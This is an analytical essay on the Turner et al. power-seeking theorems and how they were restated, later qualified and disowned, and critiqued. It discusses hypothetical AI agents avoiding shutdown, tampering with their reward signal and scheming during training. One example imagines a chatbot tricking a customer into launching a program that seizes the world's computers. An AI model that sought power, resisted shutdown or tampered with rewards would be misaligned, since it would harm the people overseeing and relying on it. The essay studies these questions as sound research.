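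The count also depends on what one treats as a goal, which the phrase "most AIs" does not specify. On AXRP, Turner described goals that assign a value to the whole record of what an agent does and observes, rather than to the states it reaches. If one counts all such goals in a deterministic environment, every action is optimal for equally many of them, so the tendency to seek power disappears. It returns strongly if the goals depend only on what the agent observes.

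### "Tends to be optimal" becomes "will"

Every version of the paper has "tend" in its title, so the authors bear less responsibility for "will", though they sometimes used that word with a qualifier, as in the early draft's "will usually". Even "tend" may suggest more than the theorems guarantee, since an action needs only half of the untied permutations in each orbit to meet the paper's definition.

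John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* as part of the forum's look back at its best writing from 2019. He praised it for proving that instrumental convergence is "highly probable under a wide range of conditions". This is a fair description of examples in which one action leads to thousands of outcomes and another leads to one, but it is too strong for the general theorems, which guarantee only a probability of at least half.

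Another mistaken version of the claim is that agents always head for the most powerful state available. The choice between college and trade school is a counterexample. Turner noticed early on that this seemed to be a common reading and said it was usually right but sometimes false. He corrected it again when Filan asked about it in 2021.

### POWER becomes power over people

The formal quantity is written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday idea of power, but the two words sound the same aloud, so a podcast listener has to work out which one the speaker means.

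Turner defended the name "power" on AXRP by pointing out that the French word *pouvoir* means both "power" and "to be able to". That is a good reason to use the word for an ability to achieve goals. But power to do things is different from power over somebody else, because a person can gain the first kind, for example by learning to swim, without taking anything from anyone.

Wentworth's main criticism was that the model is too simple to express this difference. An MDP treats the whole world as one state with no separate parts, which makes it hard to describe resources, several agents competing for them, or which parts of the world an agent controls. In Turner's noughts and crosses example, the opponent is a fixed set of replies built into the rules of the environment. A summary that describes AI taking power from people is therefore describing something the basic model can barely represent.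 Turner accepted Wentworth's criticism at once, though he still saw value in theorems that don't depend on how one divides up the world.

Filan raised the same problem with an everyday example. If one person invents the computer and sells copies to others, everyone can do more than before. Turner replied that he didn't yet understand such cases formally, but he expected the real world to be fiercely competitive already, so most straightforward ways for an AI to gain power would involve taking it from people. This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't part of the theorem.

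In preliminary work, Turner and Jacob Stavrianos extended the idea of power to strictly competitive games, in which the players' scores always add up to the same total. They did this by asking how well each player could do against the other's actual strategy.

One player's gain in this kind of power is not always the other's loss, even in chess. Suppose two poor chess players compete for a single point. Each plays so badly that the other could win for certain by playing well, so each has the power to win the whole point. Their power adds up to two points, although only one is available. As they improve, the sum falls, and it equals one point only when neither player could do better by changing strategy (a Nash equilibrium). If one player gets worse, the opponent gains power but that player's own power stays the same.

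Still, the authors repeatedly connected POWER with harm to people. A forum commenter asked what the results meant for Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops tracking what you care about once you optimise for it. In the commenter's summary, optimising a proxy for your true goal makes the true goal harder to optimise. Turner agreed that this should generally be true, and attributed it to "the agent's drive to take power / resources from us". Bostrom had objected to this use of "drive", and nothing in the theorems corresponds to "from us".

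A later commenter showed how much the post's argument depended on the name "power-seeking" by restating it in two steps. The first step is that one can prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal and meets a plausible definition of power-seeking. The second is "Therefore we should expect RL agents to seek power, which is bad." The first step is close to what the theorems show, and nearly all the substitutions occur in the inference from the first step to the second.

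The commenter then described the same mathematics in a reassuring way, arguing that agents should be expected to avoid irreversible changes because such changes are undesirable and keeping options open tends to be optimal. Turner objected that an agent moving through a branching tree uses up its options whatever it does. The commenter replied with a modified tree in which one branch lets the agent turn back, and expected agents to choose that branch most often. This description and the power-seeking one both go beyond the theorems, but far fewer people would have found the result alarming if Turner had called the quantity "flexibility" instead of "power".

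### Six restatements compared

Turner and Tadepalli gave the most accurate short summary of the result in the abstract of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They wrote that when an agent can see its whole environment, "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power", in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open. They added in the next sentence that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be close to optimal.

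The table shows which substitutions six of these statements make. "Partly" means that the wording leans towards the everyday meaning without fully adopting it.

| Restatement | "Optimal policy" becomes "AI" or "agents" | A count of reward functions becomes a claim about agents | "Tends to be optimal" becomes a forecast | POWER becomes harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, early draft of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* ("malign") | No | Yes | No | Yes |
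| Wentworth's review ("highly probable") | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Commenter on Goodhart's law | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turner on AXRP ("option value") | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Commenter on naming ("therefore") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Turner and Tadepalli | No | No | No | No |

These six statements by authors and close readers show that the authors made some of the substitutions themselves, and that the result could be described accurately in one sentence. They can't show how often people misdescribed it. Even Turner and Tadepalli's sentence is too broad in one respect, because full observability alone isn't enough and the sentence omits the symmetry that the theorems require.

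The first readers also had little reason to examine the wording closely. Filan pointed out on AXRP that many people in AI alignment already believed the conclusion, and asked whether the paper had changed anyone's mind. Turner could think of perhaps a handful of significant changes of mind. He had also found that some alignment researchers, when they learned that the tendency fails under certain narrow conditions, kept their belief and became suspicious of the model.

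## What did the authors later say about optimality and reward?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner in a forum discussion that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Turner, who was still developing the theory, disagreed at length but later added a note conceding the point.

### Spherical cows

Ngo's first example was humans. If the reward is reproductive fitness, the optimal policy for a human is the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. That optimal policy doesn't help predict what actual people do.

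Turner gave two reasons for studying optimal policies. Researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, so they should know how that policy behaves. Optimal behaviour is also easier to theorise about than nearly optimal behaviour, which makes it a sensible place to start. He immediately admitted that these proofs cover only "tabular" algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses those for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of the theory carries over to the methods people do use. He added that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

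Turner felt as if he were explaining how spherical cows roll downhill and being told that real cows aren't spheres. He thought one should start with the simplified model and then work out which differences from reality matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different thing altogether. He said it was as if Turner could make the cow a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, in which case the model would predict that the cow swallows the hill. Ngo argued that an optimal policy is a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation, rather than a very high degree of skill, and that the two look alike only in very simple cases.

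Turner's best reply compared a very capable agent to the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Turner couldn't predict Kasparov's opening move, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, we can rule out some behaviour by a very capable agent if even an ordinary person can see a better option. Turner contrasted a bad use of the theorems with a good one. In the bad use, some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god. Those actions are optimal for almost every goal, but an agent that is merely clever may never find them. The good use concerns shutdown. If shutdown is a single dead end, and people can easily see that most goals are better served by avoiding it, a superintelligent agent can presumably see that too.

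This is a decent argument, and it doesn't require the agent to be optimal, but it does require the agent to have one of the goals that the theorems count. Ngo's last objection was to that requirement. Designers train an agent with a reward function, but any power-seeking would come from the goals the agent learned in training, which may be very different from that function. Perhaps neural networks are good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. If so, agents trained on almost any reward function could score well without developing instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important, but remained highly sceptical that his theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

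In the later note, which is undated, Turner was much blunter. He wrote that Ngo had been "very right", that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that not listening was a serious error that made his work far less useful. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about utility functions inside an agent, defined over whatever concepts the agent uses to plan, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

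Turner may have conceded slightly too much. Ngo had good reasons to doubt that optimal policies resemble trained agents, but he offered mostly analogies to support his further claim that studying optimal policies does harm. The best evidence for that claim is Turner's later account of his own career.

### What a reward does during training

Turner explained the gap between rewards and goals in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The post is about deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Many of the methods in this field descend from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In its simplest form, the algorithm lets the agent act, looks at the reward that follows, and changes the network by this rule:

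θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ are the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The learning rate α scales the steps, and R is the total reward the agent received. The reward enters the rule only as a multiplier, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

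The choice between Candy and Wait makes a small example. Take a policy with a single parameter θ, which goes to Candy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

For this policy, the gradient is 1 − p if the agent goes to Candy and −p if it waits. Let θ start at 0, so p is 50%, and let α be 1. Going to Candy earns a total of 1, and waiting for a hug earns 2.

If the agent goes to Candy on its first try, the rule adds 1 × 1 × 0.5 to θ, and p rises to 62%. A second visit raises p to 71%, and a third raises it to 76%. The agent has about a 22% chance of starting with three visits to Candy. Each visit makes it more likely to choose the worse option, only because it hasn't yet tried the better one. If Candy had earned 3, the first step would have raised p to 82%.

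The reward in this calculation changes a number and has no further role. The calculation doesn't involve an agent that represents its reward or wants more of it. A policy with one parameter can't want anything, but the same kind of rule also trains very large networks, where it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. In Turner's words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". His example is an agent rewarded for picking up rubbish. The reward strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away, but the agent doesn't learn from it how good it is for the rubbish to be gone.

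The example involved a run of bad luck, but the average update favours waiting. At the start, one trip to Candy raises θ by 0.5 and one wait lowers it by 1. The two are equally likely, so θ falls by 0.25 per try on average. In general, the average step under Williams's rule goes in the direction that raises expected reward. More recent versions such as PPO, from 2017, also compare each result with what the agent could have expected and scale the step by the difference, known as the advantage. If the expected total is 1.5, Candy has an advantage of −0.5, and trying it once lowers p from 50% to 44%. With small enough steps and enough exploration, this agent would very probably learn to wait.

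Training therefore pushes a policy towards higher reward. But it doesn't follow that the policy will ever be optimal, or that a capable agent trained this way will have reward as its goal.

### Where the argument breaks

Turner predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He also concluded that a reward function is not best understood as a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to each other.

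To see what this does to the theorems, it helps to write out the argument that many readers of the 2021 paper had in mind:

1. Designers choose a reward function.
2. Training produces an agent that pursues whatever the function rewards, and does so close to optimally.
3. For most reward functions, optimal policies keep options open and avoid shutdown.
4. Trained agents will therefore probably do the same.

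Step 3, the mathematical result, still holds in environments with the right symmetries, but Turner's argument undercuts step 2. If a reward function is a schedule for adjusting a network, then counting reward functions means counting possible training schedules, which doesn't establish how many of the trained agents have goals that favour power.

The forecast that AI won't want reward does little to weaken the case for applying the theorems. They become relevant if the reward function describes what the agent is after, whether or not the agent cares about the reward signal itself. Suppose a program learns chess from a reward for winning, and comes to care about winning but not about the number it receives. Its goal would still match the reward function, and one could still ask which moves serve that goal. The conclusion about utility functions weakens the case more, because it removes the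 general reason to expect such a match.

Ngo, who had tried to explain a similar idea in his own report, thought that Turner was putting it far too strongly and that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner believed. Another reply, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, accepted both conclusions as true and important but proposed rephrasing and narrowing them. Its title makes a good point, since the people who build these systems usually want high reward and tend to keep the methods that achieve it and drop the rest. This puts pressure on the systems even if none of them cares about reward.

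### Regret about the time spent

Turner also had a more personal regret, about how he had chosen his problems. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking "way earlier". In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan had suggested that Turner draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem, but Turner found the idea uncomfortable. Proving new theorems in an area with clear boundaries felt better, whether or not the theorems were important.

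A reader asked Turner why he wished he had stopped, since a better understanding of power-seeking seemed useful. Turner answered that it was more useful than nothing, but he doubted that a future historian would write that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. The reader thought one might, and added that the paper had already helped to convince machine learning researchers, who took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay.

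That defence is awkward because, by Turner's later account, the paper's formality made it persuasive even where the formal part didn't support the conclusion.

In the same retrospective, he listed the 2021 paper and its sequel among the things he was proud of. He wrote that instrumental convergence had been a mystery to him in 2019, "and now it's not".

### The disclaimer in the paper

In a post about the sequel to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner wrote that the first paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as what the agent optimises, and that the sequel makes it less strongly. By then he had added disclaimers to the first paper, and he thought they made the updated version "at least passable in this regard".

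The revised paper's disclaimer about reward is easy to miss because it is in the first footnote. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, reproduces the opening of the revised text. The footnote is attached to the sentence in which the authors treat optimal policies as a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents". It says the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. It adds that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for victory, and sometimes not, citing Turner's 2022 work for the latter.

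The sentence itself stayed as it was, so anyone who reads only the main text won't find out what it takes for granted.

The authors warned about the gap between optimal and learned policies in the comment that accompanies the final preprint, separately from the footnote about reward. An agent can fall short of optimality even when the reward function describes its goal, and vice versa. A poor chess player who badly wants to win has a goal that the reward function describes perfectly, but plays far from optimally. A dog that sits on command every time behaves optimally by its trainer's standard, but may only want the biscuit.

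These changes, including the footnote, appear only in the preprint. The NeurIPS version dates from 2021, before Turner published his argument about reward. The conference's page for *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives the abstract in its old wording, with "the objectives we specify for them", and has no correction or note.

### The edit of May 2023

Turner was much harsher about the blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In his edit of 16 May 2023, he called it beautiful but practically irrelevant to alignment, and wrote that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed *Reward is not the optimization target*, which he recommended to anyone who was going to read only one of his alignment posts.

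Another copy of the edit has an extra sentence giving the reasons: reward functions are not goals, real-world policies are not optimal, and reward usually serves to supply the gradients that update the network. On his website, Turner has replaced the edit with a note in which he warns that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception that can "seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works". He also compares reward signals to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data.

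None of these remarks withdraws a theorem. Turner objects that the post answers a question of little use to people working on alignment. He and his co-authors were much milder in the footnote, where they said that reward matches goals in some cases but not in others. That would leave the theorems some relevance, while "practically irrelevant" leaves them almost none. The footnote is easier to defend, since chess is a real example, but the edit is the better guide to what Turner thinks.

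He directed readers of the post to the sequel, which he said moves away from optimal policies and treats reward functions more realistically. The sequel may still not do enough to connect the theory to trained agents.

### The 2024 post

In March 2024 Turner criticised the whole field for a mistake he had also made. His criticism appeared in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which began as a memo for a retreat ("x-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction). He quoted Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as saying that reinforcement learning methods typically involve building a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense. He wrote that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls the strength of updates, and that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward.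 Because of this idea, he wrote, he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

He joked about the theorems in a footnote, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He had written "two papers on them", the 2021 paper and its sequel.

A counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a certain kind of system because many possible systems are of that kind. Turner mainly criticised the argument that AI systems will probably scheme, or behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later, because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. His reply, borrowed from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, uses the example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a set of sample sums. A vast number of functions fit the samples perfectly, and almost all of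 them give wrong answers to new sums. The fraction that gets even half of the new sums right is too small to compute with standard high-precision tools. By a counting argument, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice such networks learn to add, because training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit.

The power-seeking theorems are based on counting rearrangements of a reward function, so the addition example does not refute them. But the example is a good reason not to use that count to predict how trained systems will behave, which has been its most common use in arguments about AI risk.

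Turner's claim was also narrower than his title suggests. It covered large models that first learn to predict text and then receive a light round of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He explicitly left out systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and he was not arguing that alignment is easy. A commenter asked about a general AI trained for a very long time on rewards for results, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different situations. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, though he wasn't convinced that it would lead to disaster by default. Even in 2024, the discussion included doubts about whether the training of the leading language models still counted as light.

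### DreamerV3 and AlphaZero

Several commenters thought that Turner had picked algorithms that suited his argument. REINFORCE and PPO are "model-free", meaning they adjust a policy without predicting how the world will respond to it. A "model-based" method uses such predictions to work out the consequences of different actions, which makes it much closer to the old picture of an agent that looks for the course of action with the highest total reward.

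A defender of Turner argued that the core of the best reinforcement learning algorithms had changed little in more than thirty years, citing a recent finding by the AI company Cohere that plain REINFORCE beat PPO at training language models on human feedback.

One commenter answered that Bostrom had specified algorithms that gradually build up an evaluation function, as in a program that learns to judge backgammon positions, and that REINFORCE was not among them. These algorithms estimate how an action will affect the sum of future rewards, so they are attempts to maximise that sum more consistently than REINFORCE does.

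The same commenter brought up DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. It had achieved record results on a range of problems, and the commenter saw it as a clear step towards systems that maximise utility. The commenter added that training on human feedback shouldn't count because it doesn't build new capabilities. The next reply discussed a side issue about learning from stored data and didn't address DreamerV3.

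DreamerV3 is a mixed case because it uses its model to generate imagined experience but trains its policy on that experience with REINFORCE-type updates, so the multiplier is still there. Programs that search through possible futures before each move are a stronger objection, and Turner responded to it. He agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximises reward, but said that trying to approximate it is a bad use of computing power. He would call a practical model-based agent "reward-driven" if it worked well and owed most of its success to direct search. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, doesn't meet that test, because its network plays extremely well even without search.

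Another critic thought this was backwards. AlphaZero's network estimates how good a position is, the search uses these estimates to look ahead, and the network then learns from the results. The longer the search runs, the closer it gets to the true value of each move, and the less the errors in the estimates matter. The network is therefore something like a store of answers the search has already worked out, and adding one to a program doesn't change what the program computes. The critic also pointed out that when such programs are ahead, they will give up pieces or territory to make the win more certain, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Turner maintained that the system might be aiming at something that had accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces, rather than at the reward signal.

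The critic has the better case on the theorems. If AlphaZero aims to win, its goal and its reward function favor the same outcomes, so it doesn't matter which one is called the target. Turner and his co-authors had already conceded this in their footnote about chess. The argument about reward therefore can't by itself make the theorems irrelevant to systems like AlphaZero. Other limits still apply, since AlphaZero doesn't play perfectly and its environment is only a game board, with no off switch.

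One commenter disputed Turner's forecast that trained agents won't value reward itself, arguing that tampering with the reward signal is almost always close to optimal. The commenter added that if a capable agent ever tried it and succeeded, the update rule would strongly reinforce whatever had led to the attempt. Turner thought the best argument against his position was that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often end up caring about something close to their own reward.

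In the most useful comment for understanding the theorems, a reader distinguished between a policy that training has *optimised for* some quantity and a policy that is *optimal for* it. Selection for high reward need not produce a policy that chooses its actions by their reward, let alone one that gets the most reward possible. The reader thought that many people had unknowingly treated the first kind of policy as the second, and explained why the mistake was understandable. Around 2017 the most impressive systems were programs such as AlphaGo, which searched for actions that scored well on a learned objective, and many people expected future AI to work in the same way. By 2024 nearly everyone who used reinforcement learning on the leading language models was using variants of policy gradients. On this account, Turner's starting assumption became considerably less reasonable between the time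 he made it and the time he disowned it.

The same reader warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that policy gradients can never produce an intelligent agent that pursues goals, because all they do is strengthen rewarded behaviour. Some people similarly conclude that a system trained to predict the next word can't be intelligent. Knowing how the update rule changes a network isn't enough to tell what kind of agent the network will become.

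### Turner's pride, and his co-authors

On his website, Turner writes that he still likes the 2021 paper, is proud of it and thinks it is well written within its scope. He also approved of its gloomy tone about the risks of artificial general intelligence, although he added in September 2024 that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical side of alignment. But he recommends the sequel over the first paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine learning researchers, because the sequel at least has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

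Nearly all of these statements are Turner's alone. The revised preprint appeared under all five names, so Smith, Shah, Critch and Tadepalli formally share responsibility for the footnote and the reworded abstract. Tadepalli also co-wrote the sequel, including its warning about trained agents. Beyond these papers, none of the four seems to have individually made a public statement limiting or withdrawing a reading of the theorems. All five have jointly acknowledged that reward functions don't always describe a trained agent's goals and that optimal policies can differ greatly from learned ones. Turner judged the work practically irrelevant to alignment, but his co-authors may or may not agree.

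## What do "most reward functions" and "power" mean for real systems?

Even if training did produce an agent that pursued its reward function optimally, the agent would have only one reward function, whereas the theorems compare all the permutations of that function. "Power" in the theorems also means only the agent's own ability to achieve goals. The theorems' relevance to such an agent would therefore depend on which reward functions people are likely to give it and on how its power would affect everyone else.

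### From independent rewards to permutations

In early versions of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors assumed that each state's reward was an independent draw from the same distribution. They wrote in one draft that without this assumption they "could not prove much of interest", because a distribution can be tailored to favour any action.

Even with independent rewards, which action is more likely to be optimal can depend on the shape of the reward distribution. Suppose that in Turner's candy example the agent must wait two steps before it can choose between Chocolate and Hug, and that γ is 0.2. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, going straight to Candy is optimal 49% of the time. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², going straight to Candy is optimal 51% of the time.

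The authors also raised a more serious objection in the draft, that seeking POWER might be optimal for randomly chosen goals but rarely for the goals people would actually choose. They suspected this was wrong and gave three examples: rewarding an agent every time it cleans a room, creates a vaccine for a deadly virus or makes coffee. A switched-off agent can't earn any of these rewards.

This argument improves on Russell's coffee robot example by answering LeCun's objection that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. A robot that earns a reward for every cup never finishes. The argument is good, but it is based on three particular goals and doesn't depend on the theorems or on counting reward functions.

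Turner spent half a year looking on and off for a way to drop the assumption of independent rewards. The solution was the swap of states behind the orbit argument, which he had already used to prove the earlier results. The swap works regardless of where the original reward function came from.

Turner explained the change with the computer game Minesweeper, in which a player clicks on tiles and loses by hitting a hidden mine. The old theorems were like learning that at least half the tiles have mines, which matters to a player who clicks at random. The new ones were like learning that for every tile, either that tile or its mirror image across the diagonal has a mine, so whatever method a player uses to choose tiles, either that method or its mirror image will hit a mine at least half the time.

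The new result is stronger because it covers every method of choosing, but a player could still avoid every mine. If all the mines are on or above the diagonal, someone who always clicks below it is safe, and the result implies only that a mirror-image player would lose every time. Similarly, the permutation count shows that if a competent designer's choices are safe, many permuted versions of them are not, but it can't show that the designer will choose a dangerous reward function.

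In the blog post with the Minesweeper analogy, Turner suggested that the theory was beginning to explain why alignment is so hard by default. He later added a note saying that, as of 2024, he no longer endorsed the post. He still considered its technical explanations correct, but its speculation seemed wrong to him.

### Which reward functions would anyone use?

Turner and his co-authors acknowledged this gap in the final version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They noted in a footnote that people are more likely to specify some permutations than others. In the discussion, they added that designers try to specify good reward functions, and that irregular chance events can leave an environment without the symmetry the theorems need.

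Turner went further in a later blog post, calling it unrealistic to assume that if people might specify a reward function, they might also specify any permutation of it. In an environment with a trillion states, nobody can choose a separate reward for each one. Designers reward features they can observe, such as a dot eaten in Pac-Man, a touchdown in football or a Rubik's cube solved by a robot hand. Most permutations of these rewards would assign high and low values to states in no pattern that anyone could write down.

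He illustrated the effect with a small grid that has five end squares. Two are on the left and have triangles, and three are on the right and have circles and stars. If each square has its own reward, the best one is on the right in 3/5 of the arrangements of the rewards. If the reward depends only on the shape, the proportion rises to 2/3, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

Describing goals by their features can also weaken the tendency. If a reward function can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are two features to permute, and as many reward functions favour dying as favour surviving. Turner noted that if reward functions could instead depend on individual states, those favouring survival might outnumber those favouring death by 1,000 to 1 or more in the same environment.

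In another of his examples, an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If any weight is positive, Turner expected training to produce an agent that gathers that resource. If all the weights are negative, he expected the agent to learn to throw its resources away and become indifferent to losing. Permuting weights that are all negative never produces a positive one, so whether the agent gathers resources depends on which weights people would plausibly choose. Nobody who wants a good StarCraft player would make them all negative, so in this example the realistic reward functions favour gathering resources more strongly than a permutation count could show.

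Turner drew a more careful condition from these examples. The condition is that whenever people might plausibly specify a reward function that favours the smaller set of options, they might also plausibly specify the one produced by swapping its rewards. If this holds, at least half of the plausible reward functions in each orbit favour the larger set. He thought that people's ways of specifying goals are expressive enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations, but he did not show that it does.

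One might hope that safe reward functions are simpler than dangerous ones, so that people would tend to find them first. Turner had an argument against relying on this. Write each reward function as a computer program, and suppose that every extra bit of length halves its probability. Any program for a reward function that doesn't favour keeping options open becomes one that does if somebody adds a short routine to permute the rewards. If the routine takes c bits, then

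probability of favouring more options ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × probability of not favouring them.

This shows that not every reasonably simple reward function is safe, but the bound is very weak. If the routine takes 15 bits, the first probability could still be as low as 1/32,768 of the second. Turner expected the true ratio to be much closer to even, because many different permutations would work and such programs can be written in other ways. But he couldn't show that the dangerous reward functions were in the majority, because some programming languages might make the safe ones especially easy to express.

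A permutation is also an odd model of a designer's mistake. In a draft, the authors cited a known result about a reward function that is within ε of the intended one in every state. An agent that optimises it earns at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less total reward than it could have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

This bound grows as γ approaches 1, which the authors mentioned as a reason for concern, but the possible total reward grows too, and the loss stays at no more than 2% of it. Small errors spread over every state therefore do little damage. Swapping the rewards of a good state and a terrible one is a large error in two states, and the permutation count treats it as no less likely than getting everything right. Designers do make large errors, particularly about situations they never thought of, but learning how often would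 require studying designers.

### What counts as a state?

The counts also depend on how one divides the world into states. A critic pressed Turner on this in a long forum discussion that began before the revised paper was public.

The critic considered an environment shaped like a regular tree, in which every state leads to the same number of new states and no two routes ever meet. With independent rewards, every state in such a tree has the same POWER. The critic then argued that any environment can be turned into a tree like this by adding a log of everything the agent has done to the state. In the candy example, suppose that an agent at any of the three end states can still press one of two useless buttons every hour, and the log includes every press. There are now as many possible logs after Candy as after Wait, and a reward function can attach a reward to any of them, so the tendency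 to wait disappears.

The critic found this absurd, since a log that affects nothing else shouldn't make a dangerous tendency vanish. Turner accepted that most reward functions over the enlarged set of states would favour no particular action. But he replied that ordinary reward functions don't depend on the log and still favour the same actions as before. He also thought the log was unlike anything in the real world, since it keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent is destroyed, which a security camera wouldn't do.

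The critic's other example was a chatbot salesperson that earns a reward for the money customers pay, and whose messages are assumed to keep appearing in the world whatever anybody does. The critic suggested that some message might trick a customer into starting a program that takes over most of the world's computers, and that an optimal policy might send it. Turner answered that this was a claim about one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Turner argued that because nothing could expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to write, it was just filling a series of slots with text, and most reward functions would give it no reason to choose one text over another. The critic replied that it would make more sense to weight reward functions by how likely people are to build an AI that pursues them.

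I think they were both right, about different things.

 

Turner was right that the theorems imply no tendency to seek power in that environment, but the chatbot could still be dangerous, as the critic said. That most reward functions show no such tendency is not evidence that a particular agent is safe.

The critic also could not find the "sufficient conditions" mentioned in the old abstract. Turner apologised and explained that he had been discussing a much broader version that the critic hadn't seen. He admitted that he had poorly worded one sentence in the old version, which implied that keeping more control is always useful for most goals. In the new abstract, he stated that "certain environmental symmetries" are sufficient and that they exist in many environments where something can shut down or destroy the agent.

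The new abstract made the requirement on the environment clearer, though the critic still found it hard to tell which environments qualified and asked for a description in plain English. The abstract also stated that the result held for "most prior beliefs one might have" about the reward function. The count behind "most" includes every permutation of a belief, however strange, though a reader would naturally take the phrase to mean beliefs a sensible person might hold.

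Turner separately discussed a similar problem using Pac-Man. Suppose somebody claims that the red ghost can kill Pac-Man in five googolplex (an enormous number) different ways, each a separate state. Turner agreed that if an agent's reward function could distinguish all of them, most reward functions would make it optimal to die immediately. But he thought the claim was false, because what happens in the game and what the agent's design lets it observe and do together determine the MDP.

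Another researcher replied that this only moves the choice to the agent's design. One could build a Pac-Man agent that recognises just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. For that agent, avoiding the ghost would keep no more options open than dying. Turner answered that people will build some designs and not others, so the design is also a matter of fact. He argued that the prediction has "no subjective degrees of freedom" once one accounts for the environment, the likely designs and the likely reward functions for each.

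This answer is good in principle, but it requires a lot of information. Without knowing a system's design, one can't say how many states represent shutdown and how many represent everything else. In an early draft of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the authors hoped to avoid needing this information by arguing that every reasonable model of a real task would produce power-seeking. The three-state Pac-Man agent is a counterexample to that claim, although it is a poor design.

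### Power over other people

POWER doesn't measure anything about other agents, but in a draft the authors wrote that they "believe" very patient optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They weakened this to a conjecture in the finished paper.

They also cited experiments by other researchers with a related measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. In a game between a human and an artificial agent, the agent behaved like an adversary when it minimised the human's empowerment, and like a helpful companion when it maximised both its own and the human's. The researchers chose in advance whether the agent would raise or lower the human's empowerment, so the experiments don't show what happens to people when an agent cares only about its own power.

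Turner and Stavrianos's preliminary work on strictly competitive games came closer to this question. The players' total power is fixed only when neither could do better by changing strategy, so the assumption that power is a fixed quantity to fight over best fits highly skilled rivals. It is reasonable to worry about such a fight when an AI competes with other powerful AIs, but the assumption less obviously describes an AI living among people.

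The older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares represents resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own possible states and actions. At every step the agent distributes resources among the regions, trying to maximise the sum of the values it assigns to the regions over a fixed period. The agent has no reason to avoid draining a region it is indifferent to, and it will prefer to do so if it can achieve more with the resources elsewhere.

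If people live in a region like that, the result is as bad for them as anything Omohundro or Bostrom describes. But in the model, this conclusion follows from the assumption that the agent doesn't care what happens there. Removing the assumption that goals depend on resources left Turner with a theorem that doesn't represent resources or victims.

### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objected in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems don't support the conclusion that matters most. Thorstad thinks the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival needs more than Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which claims both that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them.

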